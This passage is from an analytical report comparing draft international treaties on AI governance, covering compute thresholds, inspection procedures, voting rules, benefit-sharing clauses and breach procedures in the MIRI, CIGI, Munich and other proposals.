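| Make legitimate decisions | Global dialogue | Reflect on human-level and sentient AI before either exists |

The list is illustrative, and some subjects may belong in other agreements. States could hold a global dialogue without a treaty. The military protocol would probably be the hardest to negotiate, because even the Council of Europe's members left national defence out of their convention.

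Cass-Beggs and colleagues set no dates, but they want states to adopt the convention and its first protocols "as soon as possible", because AI that endangers the whole world could arrive within a few years. Their next steps are to refine the text with governments and others, test it against difficult scenarios, fund research on the gaps, and begin formal drafting. In 2026, Singapore suggested a UN framework convention on AI.

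### The protocol on public safety

Of the nine protocols, Cass-Beggs and colleagues work out only the one on public safety. They would negotiate it early because the possible harm is so large and could come soon, and because every country has an interest in avoiding mass deaths. A core group of states could adopt it first, though it should eventually apply everywhere. They offer three possible obligations:

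- No state may allow the development or use of AI that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety within its "sphere of effective control", unless the international community authorises it.
- States must follow and enforce the standards that the international community sets, such as rules for AI developers and for companies that supply computing power.
- States must cooperate fully with verification, which could include monitoring of AI facilities.

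What these duties mean in practice depends on a model's assessed level of risk.

| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions, though states may regulate as they like |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the model |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the model until adequate safeguards exist |

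Before a company trained a new model, a scientific Commission would estimate the model's risk from tests of similar models and from indirect measures such as training compute. A political Council would already have set the boundaries between risk levels. If the risk was manageable, the company would apply for a licence from a national body accredited by an international Agency, or from the Agency itself if the country had no such body. The licence could require outside safety tests and strong protection against theft of the model.

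If the risk was higher but still tolerable, the company could not build the model, but the joint Laboratory could if the Agency recommended it, the Council approved, and the expected global benefits justified it. An Adjudicator would hear disputes and recommend penalties to the Council.

Scientists will often disagree about the risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that they produce a reasonable range of estimates and that regulators rely on the most cautious ones. This gives developers a reason to improve the science of risk assessment, but it also shifts the dispute to which estimates are reasonable. If one research group put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and another at one in a million, the decision to accept or dismiss the 5% estimate could determine whether anyone may build the model.

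How strict the protocol becomes would depend on how AI develops. If AI advances slowly and methods of control improve, national licences would be enough for most models that need any common rules. If AI advances quickly and nobody can control it reliably, even the joint laboratory would refrain from training the most powerful models, and regulators would have to keep computing power away from anyone outside the system. The protocol would then resemble the MIRI agreement. This flexibility is useful when nobody knows how AI will develop, but a parliament asked to ratify the protocol could not tell how strict the rules would be.

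The ban on unacceptable risk is the closest to a usable clause. It identifies who has the duty, what they must prevent and when an exception applies. A drafter would still need to replace "the international community" with a body that can give authorisation, presumably the Council. The exception also conflicts with the four-level scheme, under which nobody may develop AI of unacceptable risk until safeguards reduce the danger. It is unclear whether a state's sphere of effective control includes a data centre that one of its companies runs abroad.

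The other two obligations are weaker as draft text because they depend on standards and inspections that do not exist yet. The proposal specifies no compute threshold, voting majority or inspection procedure. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe their recommendations as preliminary and leave the choice of obligations to further research and negotiation. A lawyer could turn the institutions and risk levels into treaty articles fairly quickly, but states would still have to agree where each level begins.

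### One convention or several treaties

The alternative to a framework convention is a set of separate treaties, each with detailed rules on a narrow subject. Villalobos and Maas fear that this approach would divide the world into blocs. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead. China might then organise a rival treaty with countries of the Global South, one that set stricter duties on risk and shared benefits more generously. A single convention could contain vague commitments on both safety and benefit-sharing. It would also assure smaller states a place in later negotiations, because powerful states would find it harder to choose new partners for each issue.

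Villalobos and Maas also appeal to the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can still control it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to control. A framework convention lets states start early and add details once they understand more. A detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in bad rules for decades, since multilateral treaties are very hard to amend. Vague commitments also set only a minimum, so ambitious governments can pass stricter laws at home.

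The same vagueness creates the main risks. Governments may do only the minimum while the public believes that the problem is under control. Protocols can also take many years. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. Villalobos and Maas count 10 years from the biodiversity convention to one protocol and 21 to another. The ozone protocol was much faster and was concluded less than three years after its convention.

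Even three years is a long time for AI. Epoch AI reports that the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, a rate that would make them 125 times larger in that time. Villalobos and Maas cite another reason to expect delay, from the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück. States usually choose a framework because they cannot agree on anything more specific, so they still disagree when they start on the protocols.

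Some states may also ratify the convention but stay out of the protocols. This matters more for AI than for many other subjects because few countries have companies that can train the largest models. If the United States or China joined CIGI's convention but not its safety protocol, that country's companies could continue as before, and its diplomats would still sit in the Conference of the Parties.

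Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention that would cover many subjects but set detailed duties wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by setting detailed rules on transport and leaving liability for a later protocol. An AI convention could ban certain systems outright and have an institution verify compliance from the start. If states rejected full verification, the convention could set up a basic system that the Conference of the Parties could develop without a new protocol.

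The convention could also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and offer compliant states economic advantages such as access to markets. These additions would help, but states required to negotiate a protocol would still not be required to agree on one. The 2023 compute-cap draft's promise of a future agency has the same weakness.

A hybrid also requires states to already agree on something specific. As evidence of such agreement, Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and a growing view among governments and experts that some types or uses of AI should be illegal. Support for the resolutions does not show support for any particular ban. One ban they suggest would cover highly advanced AI that can plan far ahead. That ban would be harder to negotiate now than when they proposed it, because companies now sell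 AI agents for long, complicated tasks.

### The Munich draft

The Munich draft covers a different set of harms. According to the white paper *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, which Alexander Kriebitz and Caitlin Corrigan edited, the draft would extend existing human rights to AI, and states would have both to avoid violations themselves and to prevent violations by others. The white paper describes these duties:

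- States must prohibit uses of AI that inherently conflict with human rights law or the UN Charter. Possible examples include inciting ethnic hatred, enabling cybercrime and making sexual images of people without their consent.
- They must take special precautions in areas such as healthcare, employment, education, policing and the courts, and pay particular attention to irreversible decisions that put lives at stake.
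- They must ensure that people can opt out of AI systems, understand decisions that affect them, contest unjust results and obtain a remedy.
- They must hold multinational companies responsible for harm to human rights anywhere in the world, and address harm in the supply chain, for example to content moderators and to communities near mines.

The draft would also protect the collective rights of indigenous peoples. It includes "neurorights", emerging rights that would protect people's minds from technology that can read or alter brain activity. This goes further than applying existing rights to a new technology, although creating new rights is not the main aim, according to the white paper.

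The Munich draft's duties differ greatly from CIGI's. CIGI's safety protocol would leave a program that ranks job applicants to national law, because the program poses no threat to global public safety. The Munich draft treats employment as a high-risk area, and a rejected applicant could demand an explanation and challenge the result. If an unreleased model could help someone design a pandemic virus, the CIGI protocol could forbid anyone to build it. The Munich duties would give a government much less reason to intervene during training, because they mostly concern the purposes people use AI for and the harm that follows.

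The two proposals overlap on manipulation because CIGI's possible protocol on freedom of thought has much the same purpose as the Munich draft's neurorights. For supervision, the Munich draft would rely on a special rapporteur, an independent expert who investigates and reports. UN rapporteurs cannot give states orders, whereas CIGI's Council could apply sanctions.

Kriebitz and Corrigan's white paper describes the Munich draft as a "living document", with general clauses on prohibited uses and high-risk AI that states would update as the technology changes. The draft does not rely on protocols to add detail. The white paper recommends a UN General Assembly resolution on the draft's principles as a first step towards a binding convention. This might build support faster than a framework convention but would not bind any state.

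IEAI collected comments on the draft until the end of 2024 and said the draft was meant to start a debate rather than establish binding rules. IEAI's *Building Momentum for a Global AI and Human Rights Framework* reports that the draft's supporters formally presented it at the UN Human Rights Council in March 2025. A meeting at Stellenbosch University in South Africa followed in August. The university's Policy Innovation Lab reports that participants broadly agreed on the need for a binding global framework, and that there were calls to involve the African Union. The participants came from universities and government, but their agreement does not commit any state to negotiate.

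### One instrument with annexes

New York University's Center on International Cooperation has proposed putting everything into one negotiated document, a Global AI Governance Roadmap, which Camelli and de Mooij (2026) describe in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* as "a single, structured framework instrument with annexes". They wrote the paper in January 2026 for the UN's Global Dialogue, an annual meeting of governments, companies, scientists and civil society that the General Assembly created in 2025.

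There would be six annexes:

1. A framework for evaluating frontier models, with common tests, shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure.
2. A declaration on information integrity, covering the labelling of AI-generated media and the protection of elections.
3. A framework for access to computing power, data and skills.
4. Guidelines for governments' own use of AI.
5. A mechanism to help countries with different AI laws recognise each other's rules.
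6. A paper on options for coordinating the many institutions that work on AI.

The evaluation annex is closest to the drafts on advanced AI. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would develop it with national regulators, using safety data from the companies. The annex would create a common way to measure danger, but Camelli and de Mooij do not propose banning or pausing models that fail.

Annexes could stop states from joining only the parts of a treaty they like, which separate protocols allow. States usually accept a treaty's annexes along with its main text, so a government that wanted access to computing power would also have to accept the evaluation framework. But a dispute over one annex could hold up all six. Camelli and de Mooij argue that fields such as climate policy advanced only when states combined scattered efforts into one agreement with annexes. The climate example fits poorly,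 because the main commitments to cut emissions came in the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, years after the original convention.

They propose a timetable, which the CIGI proposal lacks. Six months of consultation would end with support for the six annexes. A year of expert discussions would follow. The last six months would produce a first draft, a negotiating text and a final version for the General Assembly. Counting from January 2026, the process would end around January 2028.

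The Roadmap's legal status is less clear. Guidelines and an options paper are not normally treaty law, and a declaration does not usually bind states, although Camelli and de Mooij want this one to contain "enforceable expectations". If the General Assembly adopted the Roadmap only by resolution, states would have no legal duty to follow it. Camelli and de Mooij also acknowledge that the Global Dialogue is a "non-negotiating format", so governments would have to change its mandate or move the final stage elsewhere.

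### Where a duty to report training runs would sit

The practical difference between these designs is easiest to see in a single duty, such as reporting a large training run before it starts.

| Design | Where the duty would sit | What binds a state on the day the text takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Article IV, with the threshold in the definitions | Report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and prevent larger ones |
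| CIGI proposal | A standard under the safety protocol | General commitments only, until the state joins the protocol and a standard exists |
| Hybrid of Villalobos and Maas | The convention itself, if states agree on it | Report runs above the agreed threshold |
| New York University proposal | The annex on evaluating frontier models | The disclosure rules if the Roadmap is a treaty, otherwise nothing |

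Under the MIRI agreement, a reported run also needs approval, which depends on a list of approved techniques that nobody has written yet. If the agreement took effect before the list was ready, every run in the supervised range would have to stop unless the agency exempted it. A state might therefore delay ratification until the agency was ready to work, to avoid a near-total halt to runs above 10²² FLOP on the first day.

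Under the CIGI proposal, a state could be a party to the convention for years without reporting anything. Ratifying the safety protocol would oblige it to follow common standards, but it would have to report only once the Agency had written a reporting requirement. In the meantime, a general commitment to reduce global risks would have some legal force. A government that did nothing might breach that commitment, but one that asked its companies for voluntary reports could probably claim to comply.

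Reporting is a good candidate for the hybrid approach because it burdens a state much less than a ban or foreign approval. Negotiators could write the duty into the convention and put the threshold in an annex that the Conference of the Parties could revise. The conference would also learn from the reports how many runs a stricter protocol would affect, and in which countries, before states had to negotiate its limits.

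## Who decides under each draft

Under any design, someone would have to set the reporting threshold, read the reports and act on them. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China make the final decisions on all of this. The MIRI book draft, published a couple of months earlier, would give every party a vote. The other texts specify much less about who governs.

### The Executive Council and the Director-General

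The MIRI agreement creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and oversees the Technical Body. At first its only members are the United States and China, which act by consensus, so a proposal fails if they disagree. Each can also veto the Technical Body's decisions on its own. Article III sets no deadline for a veto, so either country could perhaps overturn a decision that staff had already begun to carry out.

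The Council may invite other parties to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote.

The Council appoints the Technical Body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can end the term early. A recall probably requires consensus, like the Council's other active decisions. If so, one country could keep a Director-General in office after the other had lost trust in them, though the other could veto the Director-General's decisions and refuse a second term.

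The Director-General can create and close technical divisions, propose changes to definitions and safeguards, and make some urgent changes alone for 30 days. He or she may also publish details of tests on AI models if this could reduce the risk of human extinction, and a veto would do little once the details were public.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, Council members fund the regular budget in shares that the Council decides. Other parties contribute nothing to it but must pay for enforcing the rules at home. Either Council member could leave the agency without money by refusing to agree on a budget, because Article III has no fallback, such as extending the previous year's budget. It also has no fallback for appointments, so the Technical Body might start work without a head.

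### From fifteen members to two

The book draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with three organs, copied from the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Each party has one vote in the Conference, which meets at least once a year. The Conference decides overall policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the 15 members of an Executive Council, with seats shared out among the world's regions. The other five seats belong to the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General does the daily work.

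The permanent members have no veto in this Council. Eight votes out of 15 are enough to approve a challenge inspection, and ten can appoint or recall the Director-General. The ten elected members could therefore appoint a Director-General whom all five permanent members opposed. They would also form a quorum if the five stayed away.

All parties fund the agency, on a scale derived from the one the UN uses for its own budget. They can also make voluntary contributions for AI safety research and for helping member states.

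In its notes to the book draft, MIRI admitted that a central agency requires a lot of trust. States might refuse to give the agency so much authority or doubt its independence from its most powerful members. MIRI mentioned an alternative that would begin with only the United States and China and bring in other states later. It chose the broader design because it assumed that many governments would already see the danger.

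The agreement comes close to that alternative. Scher and colleagues want decision-making to reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", and they expect a small Council to adapt the rules faster. They think each power can get the assurance it needs, with the least loss of autonomy, by relying on its own intelligence services.

Article X of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already relies on national intelligence, calling the parties' own information gathering "a key source" for the agency. ISIA would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, and would then give all parties enough evidence to judge for themselves. The Technical Body instead passes everything it receives to the United States and China, so smaller parties lose equal access to evidence as well as their votes.

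### Texts that leave the final say open

Under the 2023 compute-cap draft, states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds until they have negotiated an agency. The draft has no voting rule for these meetings. Parties would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action. The future agency could lift the compute cap, so states would ratify the cap without knowing who would hold that power.

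TAISC would create an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The related 2023 open letter gives its commission the job of monitoring, a narrower power than deciding what happens after a breach. Surviving descriptions of TAISC do not specify who would sit on the Commission or how it would vote, so its final decision-making power is unknown.

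The abstract of the conditional treaty gives the network of national AI safety institutes "authority to pause development", but the provisions make states responsible for enforcing a pause. If the American institute found an American model too dangerous, the US government would have to stop the company. Institutes in other countries could object, but the provisions do not let them overrule that government.

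The treaty also has no rule for settling disagreements among the institutes about the compute threshold. If one wanted 10²⁵ FLOP and another 10²⁶, each might apply its own figure. States without an institute would have even less influence, though the paper cites a proposal for regional institutes to support them. It also suggests that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

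In the table, a dash marks a detail that is unspecified or unknown.

| Text | Who governs | Voting rule | Can the US or China block a decision alone? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Executive Council of the US and China | Consensus | Yes | Council members |
| MIRI book draft | Conference of all parties and a 15-member Council | Mostly simple majority in the Council, two-thirds for the Director-General | Only amendments | All parties |
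| 2023 compute-cap draft | Yearly conference, then an agency still to be negotiated | — | — | — |
| TAISC | Commission | — | — | — |
| Conditional treaty | National safety institutes, with states enforcing | — | Yes, for pauses on its own developers | — |
| CIGI proposal | Conference of the Parties, with a Council under the safety protocol | — | — | — |

### A contested inspection

Suppose the United States and China have both joined the MIRI agreement, and American satellites find a large building in western China with its own power station and heavy cooling equipment. The building is not on China's register of chip clusters. The United States raises its concern with China and informs the Director-General and the Council. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain the building. It replies that the site is an aluminium smelter.

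The United States does not believe this and requests a challenge inspection. The Council considers the evidence, but China votes no, and the inspection cannot go ahead without consensus. The United States could ask the Technical Body to send its own staff, but China can veto that too. The Council also cannot declare a violation without China's agreement.

The United States still has its own intelligence, which the agreement makes more useful. American analysts can compare the satellite images with everything the Technical Body holds, including China's register, records of chip sales and reports from whistleblowers. The smelter story becomes more plausible if the records account for nearly every chip delivered to China, and much less plausible if 20,000 chips are missing. China has also promised not to hide evidence deliberately from American satellites.

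Satellites cannot show what a computer is calculating. Intelligence might give the United States good reason to suspect a secret data centre without proving that anyone was training a banned model there, but an inspection could settle that question in a day.

Even if China uses its veto, the United States may impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force without the Council's prior approval if it considers its evidence credible. China can therefore veto the mildest response but not the harshest. If the building were a smelter, China would have a reason to admit inspectors voluntarily. But if it had military secrets there unrelated to AI, it might refuse anyway, and the two countries could drift towards conflict over a site that broke no rule.

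Under the book draft, the same request would need eight votes, and China would have one. If the request passed, China could still delay by rejecting individual inspectors, or it could refuse to let any inspectors in, which would be a breach visible to everyone. Under the later agreement, China can lawfully veto the request, and other states would learn less from a veto about what China is hiding.

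Barring the inspected state from voting would work badly in a council of two, because its rival would then decide alone. Negotiators could instead give each power a yearly quota of inspections that the other may not refuse. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such quotas in their nuclear treaties. The agreement's limit of 20 inspections a year could serve as the quota.

### Whether two states should hold control

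Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Both countries can also reject any text that threatens their security, and neither is likely to accept a council that can outvote it on inspections of its military sites. MIRI made a similar case for the permanent seats in the book draft, arguing that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty would probably have failed from the start without the five original nuclear powers as central partners.

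The case against this arrangement is that all the other parties accept duties without a vote. They must admit inspectors, restrict their scientists' research and seek American and Chinese approval for medium-sized training runs. The two Council members can also amend the agreement without the others' consent. Joining is only partly voluntary, since states that stay out lose access to AI chips and remain exposed to sanctions, which may make joining the less bad option.

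A third country also has no recourse if the two powers agree with each other. If Japan suspected a secret American project, it could request an inspection, but the United States would block it. If both powers were secretly breaking the rules and preferred not to expose each other, no other party could force an investigation, whereas ISIA's Council could at least have tried to.

Effectiveness depends partly on legitimacy, because Scher and colleagues themselves expect a purely US–Chinese halt to last only a couple of years before another country catches up. After that, success depends on governments that have no vote. The researchers hope to persuade these governments to join by offering influence, security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions in reserve. These measures may be enough to make states sign, but they seem less likely to make them search hard for hidden chips or report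 their own scientists.

Requiring two countries to agree can also make the treaty less effective. A disagreement over a training run blocks the run, which errs on the side of caution, but a disagreement over an inspection blocks the inspection, which makes the treaty easier to break. A dispute over trade or Taiwan could therefore stop both permitted research and the checks on forbidden research.

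Scher and colleagues leave room for more Council members, including states with special leverage over AI. The Netherlands, home of ASML, would be a natural candidate. But under the present rules each new member would get a veto, so on a five-member Council, five countries could block inspections on their own territory. A larger Council would therefore need a different voting rule, which both founders would have to agree to.

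The case for giving the United States and China vetoes is strongest for decisions that affect the balance between them, such as raising the ban's threshold, and much weaker for decisions like whether a Brazilian university may train a language model. A drafter could let all parties vote on exemptions and the list of approved techniques, while keeping the two vetoes for changes to the main limits. Smaller states would then have some say but could not outvote either country on the central ban.

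### Taiwan's position

China claims Taiwan and would object to its joining as a state, so both MIRI texts follow the arrangement already used for Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it has repeatedly declared that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. MIRI would encourage a similar declaration or formal arrangement for AI, with Taiwan open to routine and challenge inspections.

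This arrangement avoids a dispute over Taiwan's status, but it does not fit Article I, which allows only parties to own advanced AI chips or the factories that make them. Taken literally, the article would leave Taiwan with no right to run its own chip industry, even if Taiwan followed every rule. The arrangement would need to treat Taiwan as a party under Article I.

The nuclear comparison is also weaker for the later agreement than for the book draft. The later agreement's Technical Body answers to the United States and China, while the atomic agency answers to a board of governors from many countries. China would therefore receive inspection reports from Taiwanese chip factories, including any trade secrets in them. Taiwan would probably demand an exception, and China would probably ask why American factories should not have the same one.

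Taiwan would have no vote on any of these decisions. Its best protection would be the American veto, which could stop China from using a challenge inspection to pressure the island, but only as long as the United States was willing to use it for Taiwan.

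## Benefit-sharing and joint research clauses

Most countries have no company that could train a frontier model. If Ghana, for example, joined the MIRI agreement, it would have to admit inspectors, restrict some research and look for hidden chips, with no vote on the Executive Council. Its main benefit would be a lower risk of catastrophe, but it would get most of that without joining, as long as the United States and China kept to the treaty. MIRI expects smaller countries to be the most hesitant, because the costs are large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence infrastructure. To persuade them to join, a treaty has to offer benefits that only members receive.

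### The duty to collaborate in the 2023 draft

Article VII of the 2023 compute-cap draft is a single sentence. Each party promises to "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to ensure the benefits of safe AI are "distributed globally". A state must therefore negotiate honestly, but the talks need not succeed. The article sets no amount or deadline, creates no fund, and does not define a benefit. A rich state that attended every meeting but rejected every plan for plausible reasons would probably comply.

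The word "globally" also weakens the incentive to join, since people in non-party states would share the benefits. Those benefits might be small at first, because the draft's compute limit would shut down nearly all of today's leading models.

Under Article VI, the future agency would study highly powerful AI systems to learn how to control them, and would try to ensure that developers build them only for the benefit of all humanity. It is unclear whether the agency could build such systems itself. Article II obliges every party to prohibit development above the limit and makes no exception for the agency, so a country that let the agency train a large model on its territory would breach the treaty. The agency could raise the limit, but that would raise it for everyone. A drafter who wanted the agency to do this research would have to add an explicit exemption.

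### Joint laboratories

TAISC makes an exemption for the Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which alone could train models using between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, the laboratory would also study safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Some countries without frontier AI would give up a lot under this arrangement. South Korea's A.X K2 falls within the range reserved for the laboratory, so South Korea could not train another model of that size. Its benefits in return would depend on who may use the laboratory's models, and those terms are unknown. The related 2023 open letter is a partial guide. Its signatories wanted countries to have API access to models whose abilities stay within "estimated safe limits", but they did not settle who would make the estimate or whether access would be free.

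In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a more exclusive body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for human-level AI. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would share the benefits. Miotti and Wasil would let this consortium build models above 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal is compatible with their draft treaty, which would bar companies from building models that large. But the treaty does not mention the consortium, and it promises benefits to the whole world rather than to members.

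Supporters give two main reasons for a joint laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want one because competing companies and countries may cut corners on safety. In their proposal, the laboratory would use its models only for shared global priorities, which a political Council would choose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* also cites the argument that a joint project could attract technical experts to the institutions that oversee a treaty.

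Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. A joint laboratory would reduce the pressure to hurry but would face the same technical problem. They would therefore wait, and they list a globally monitored development project and several years of success in alignment research among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. In the meantime, Article VII of their agreement requires parties to support much narrower joint research into better ways to monitor chips.

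### CIGI's three reasons for sharing

Cass-Beggs and colleagues make the fullest case for benefit-sharing. They expect markets alone to fall short in three ways:

- **Too little use.** Many people who could benefit from AI will lack access to it. In 2023, 37% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe.
- **Too few global public goods.** Companies and individual governments gain too little from producing things like vaccines, green technology and teaching materials for the whole world. States could jointly subsidise the use of AI to produce them.
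- **Unequal gains.** Much of the new wealth could go to the few people and organisations that control the most productive systems. States could tax it and redistribute it through income transfers or subsidies for essential goods.

Each reason has a matching protocol on CIGI's list, so far without a text.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to promise to share the gains from AI before those gains arrive, because they think governments are more likely to make and keep such promises early. They point to the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to donate all profits above a set level, such as 1% of world economic output. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so at that level a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed about $1 trillion, more than any company has earned. Signing would cost companies little today, but poorer countries might wait many years for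 a payment. The clause would bind only the companies that signed it, unless a treaty obliged states to impose it by law.

The order of negotiations is another problem for poorer countries. CIGI would begin with the safety protocol and expects agreement on other subjects to take longer, although it notes that governments can negotiate several protocols at once. A rich country could then ratify the safety protocol but not the one on benefit-sharing. The convention could prevent this by bringing both into force together, but a dispute about money could then delay the safety rules.

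### Chips as a reward for joining

The MIRI agreement offers parties the right to own AI chips and keep running existing models under supervision, rather than a share of the profits. Article I reserves this right for parties. Scher and colleagues describe it as a positive incentive to join. A sceptical government might call it a threat, since any country may own chips today and the agreement would take that right away from countries that refuse to sign.

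The value of the offer depends on the country. A country with large data centres would be under strong pressure to join, because its chips would wear out and it could not easily replace them. Ghana would lose much less by staying out. People in non-party states could still rent monitored chips in party states and use AI models through APIs. Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could also cut off this remote access. Doing so would make membership more attractive, but it would also take useful tools from hospitals and schools in countries that pose no danger.

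In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI recommends more generous terms. Parties could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and richer parties would give lower-income ones technical assistance and help with costs. The founding members would also do much of the groundwork for monitoring while it was most expensive.

The treaty articles contain few benefit-sharing provisions. Smaller parties owe nothing towards the regular budget, but Articles I to IX do not oblige any party to share computing clusters or help with another party's domestic costs. The non-binding preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, an idea modelled on the peaceful-use bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

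### Paid work for AI researchers

A halt would leave many AI researchers without work, and some might take their knowledge to a country outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for using incentives as well as penalties to prevent this. The Center, established in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work and in touch with scientists abroad. MIRI proposes that the coalition fund placements in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

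Matching the researchers' pay would cost far more than it did in the 1990s, when many Soviet scientists had seen their incomes collapse. Leading AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world. Even at $1 million each, supporting the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies would cost $5 billion a year. Article IX provides for monitoring researchers' employment but not for paying them. Most of the money would probably go to people in the United States and China, so the scheme might make the treaty more secure without giving Ghana a reason to join.

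### Who gets what, and who pays

| Text | Who receives what | Who pays | What a state could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap draft | Everyone, undefined benefits | Not specified | Good-faith talks |
| TAISC and the related open letter | Countries, access to safe models | Not specified | Unknown |
| MAGIC | Members, a share of the benefits | Members | Nothing until members agree on terms |
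| CIGI proposal | Everyone, access to AI, public goods and income | Possibly AI companies, through taxes or donations | Nothing until a protocol exists |
| MIRI agreement | Parties, the right to own chips and run existing models | Parties buy their own chips, and Council members fund the agency | A presumption that the agency will approve chip purchases |

The presumption in the MIRI agreement comes closest to a right, but the United States and China can each veto the agency's decisions. India could admit inspectors for years and still lose its chip supply because of a border dispute with China. A drafter could limit the veto to cases where the buyer had broken the treaty.

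Other proposals leave the terms of benefit-sharing open or omit it. *Harnessing AI* calls for an assembly to draft a treaty for an organisation that would "jointly exploit" the most advanced safe AI, but leaves the assembly to decide how to divide the proceeds. The treaty organisation in Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* would require only transparency and cooperation on a narrow set of risks, with no sharing of resources. Rich countries might find that easier to accept, but it would give poorer ones little reason to join.

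Access to trade could be a more powerful incentive. Robert Trager and colleagues propose that certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. It also reports an argument that benefit-sharing could appeal to leading AI countries because it might increase their share of the world market.

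Sharing could also spread the abilities that a treaty is meant to contain. If a country has chips in its territory, its government could seize them and start a banned project. Nobody can reliably recall copies of a model once they have spread, and scientists who leave a joint laboratory take their knowledge with them. Access through an API is safer, although users could still collect the model's answers to train a smaller one. Remote access to supervised chips also carries less risk, since inspectors can check how they are used and the host can cut off a user who breaks the rules.

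### Rewriting Article VII as an enforceable duty

A drafter could replace the promise to collaborate with a duty to provide computing time. This version borrows the chip measure and declared facilities of the MIRI agreement:

> 1. Each Party with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in declared facilities shall provide eligible Parties with 1% of those facilities' operating time each year, free of charge.
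> 2. A Party is eligible if its national income per person is below the world average. The agency shall divide the time among eligible Parties in proportion to their population.
> 3. Recipients shall use the time only by remote access and only to run models that the agency has approved. The agency shall suspend any recipient that uses the time for training or refuses an inspection.
> 4. A Party that provides less time than it owes shall pay the eligible Parties twice the market price of the missing time within 90 days. The agency shall approve no transfer of AI chips to that Party until it pays.

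A 1 percent share would give recipients the use of 10,000 H100-equivalents for every million in the facilities covered. If that were divided by population among eligible countries with 5 billion people in total, Ghana, with about 35 million, would get the equivalent of 70 chips, which would have cost about $2.2 million to buy in 2025. That could support some public services but would not transform an economy. A percentage at least grows with the world's stock of chips, while a fixed number would soon be out of date.

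The choice of recipients could cause a bigger dispute. China's income per person is close to the world average, so a small change in the statistics could make it eligible. Its population of 1.4 billion would then entitle it to more than a fifth of the time, even though it would also be one of the main donors. Negotiators could exclude donors or list the recipients in an annex.

The conditions in the third paragraph limit the risk of spreading dangerous abilities, but they also rule out training a model for a local language, which may be what a recipient most wants. The agency could allow small training runs under its supervision. Negotiators would have to decide whether the added benefit was worth the extra inspections.

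When one side breaks a bargain, the other can often stop performing its own part, but Ghana's part here includes admitting inspectors and preventing banned research. If Ghana stopped doing these things because an American company had withheld computing time, everyone would be less safe. The remedies of payment and a block on new chips put pressure on the donor instead. The United States and China would probably owe the most, but under the MIRI agreement each could veto the agency's decision to block its chips. The clause would therefore need a fifth paragraph that rules out a veto in such cases.

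## Breaches, non-parties and the use of force

Cutting off new chips might be enough to make a rich country share its computing time, but the MIRI agreement provides stronger measures, up to military attack, against a country that may be building superintelligence. Article XI deals with suspected breaches by parties, through an inquiry and then the Executive Council. Article XII lets a party act alone against other parties and non-parties.

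### An inquiry under Article XI

Suppose Canada has joined the agreement, and Japan learns that 2,000 H100s sold to a Canadian company are missing from Canada's register. Japan complains, and Canada has five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they think even five may be too long.

They are probably right. At half their top 8-bit speed, 2,000 H100s would need about six days to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the chips were already running when Japan complained, the training could be nearly over by the time Canada had to reply. Article XI does not require Canada to act on the chips in the meantime. A drafter could require the accused state to switch off disputed chips during an inquiry, but this would help only if Canada admitted having them.

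If the explanation does not satisfy Japan, it can ask the Council to arbitrate. The Council may share what it knows, have the Technical Body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve an inspection. It has no deadline. If it finds a violation, it can do any of the following:

- require more monitoring of Canada's AI activities, or restrict them further
- require Canada to give up AI hardware
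- call for sanctions
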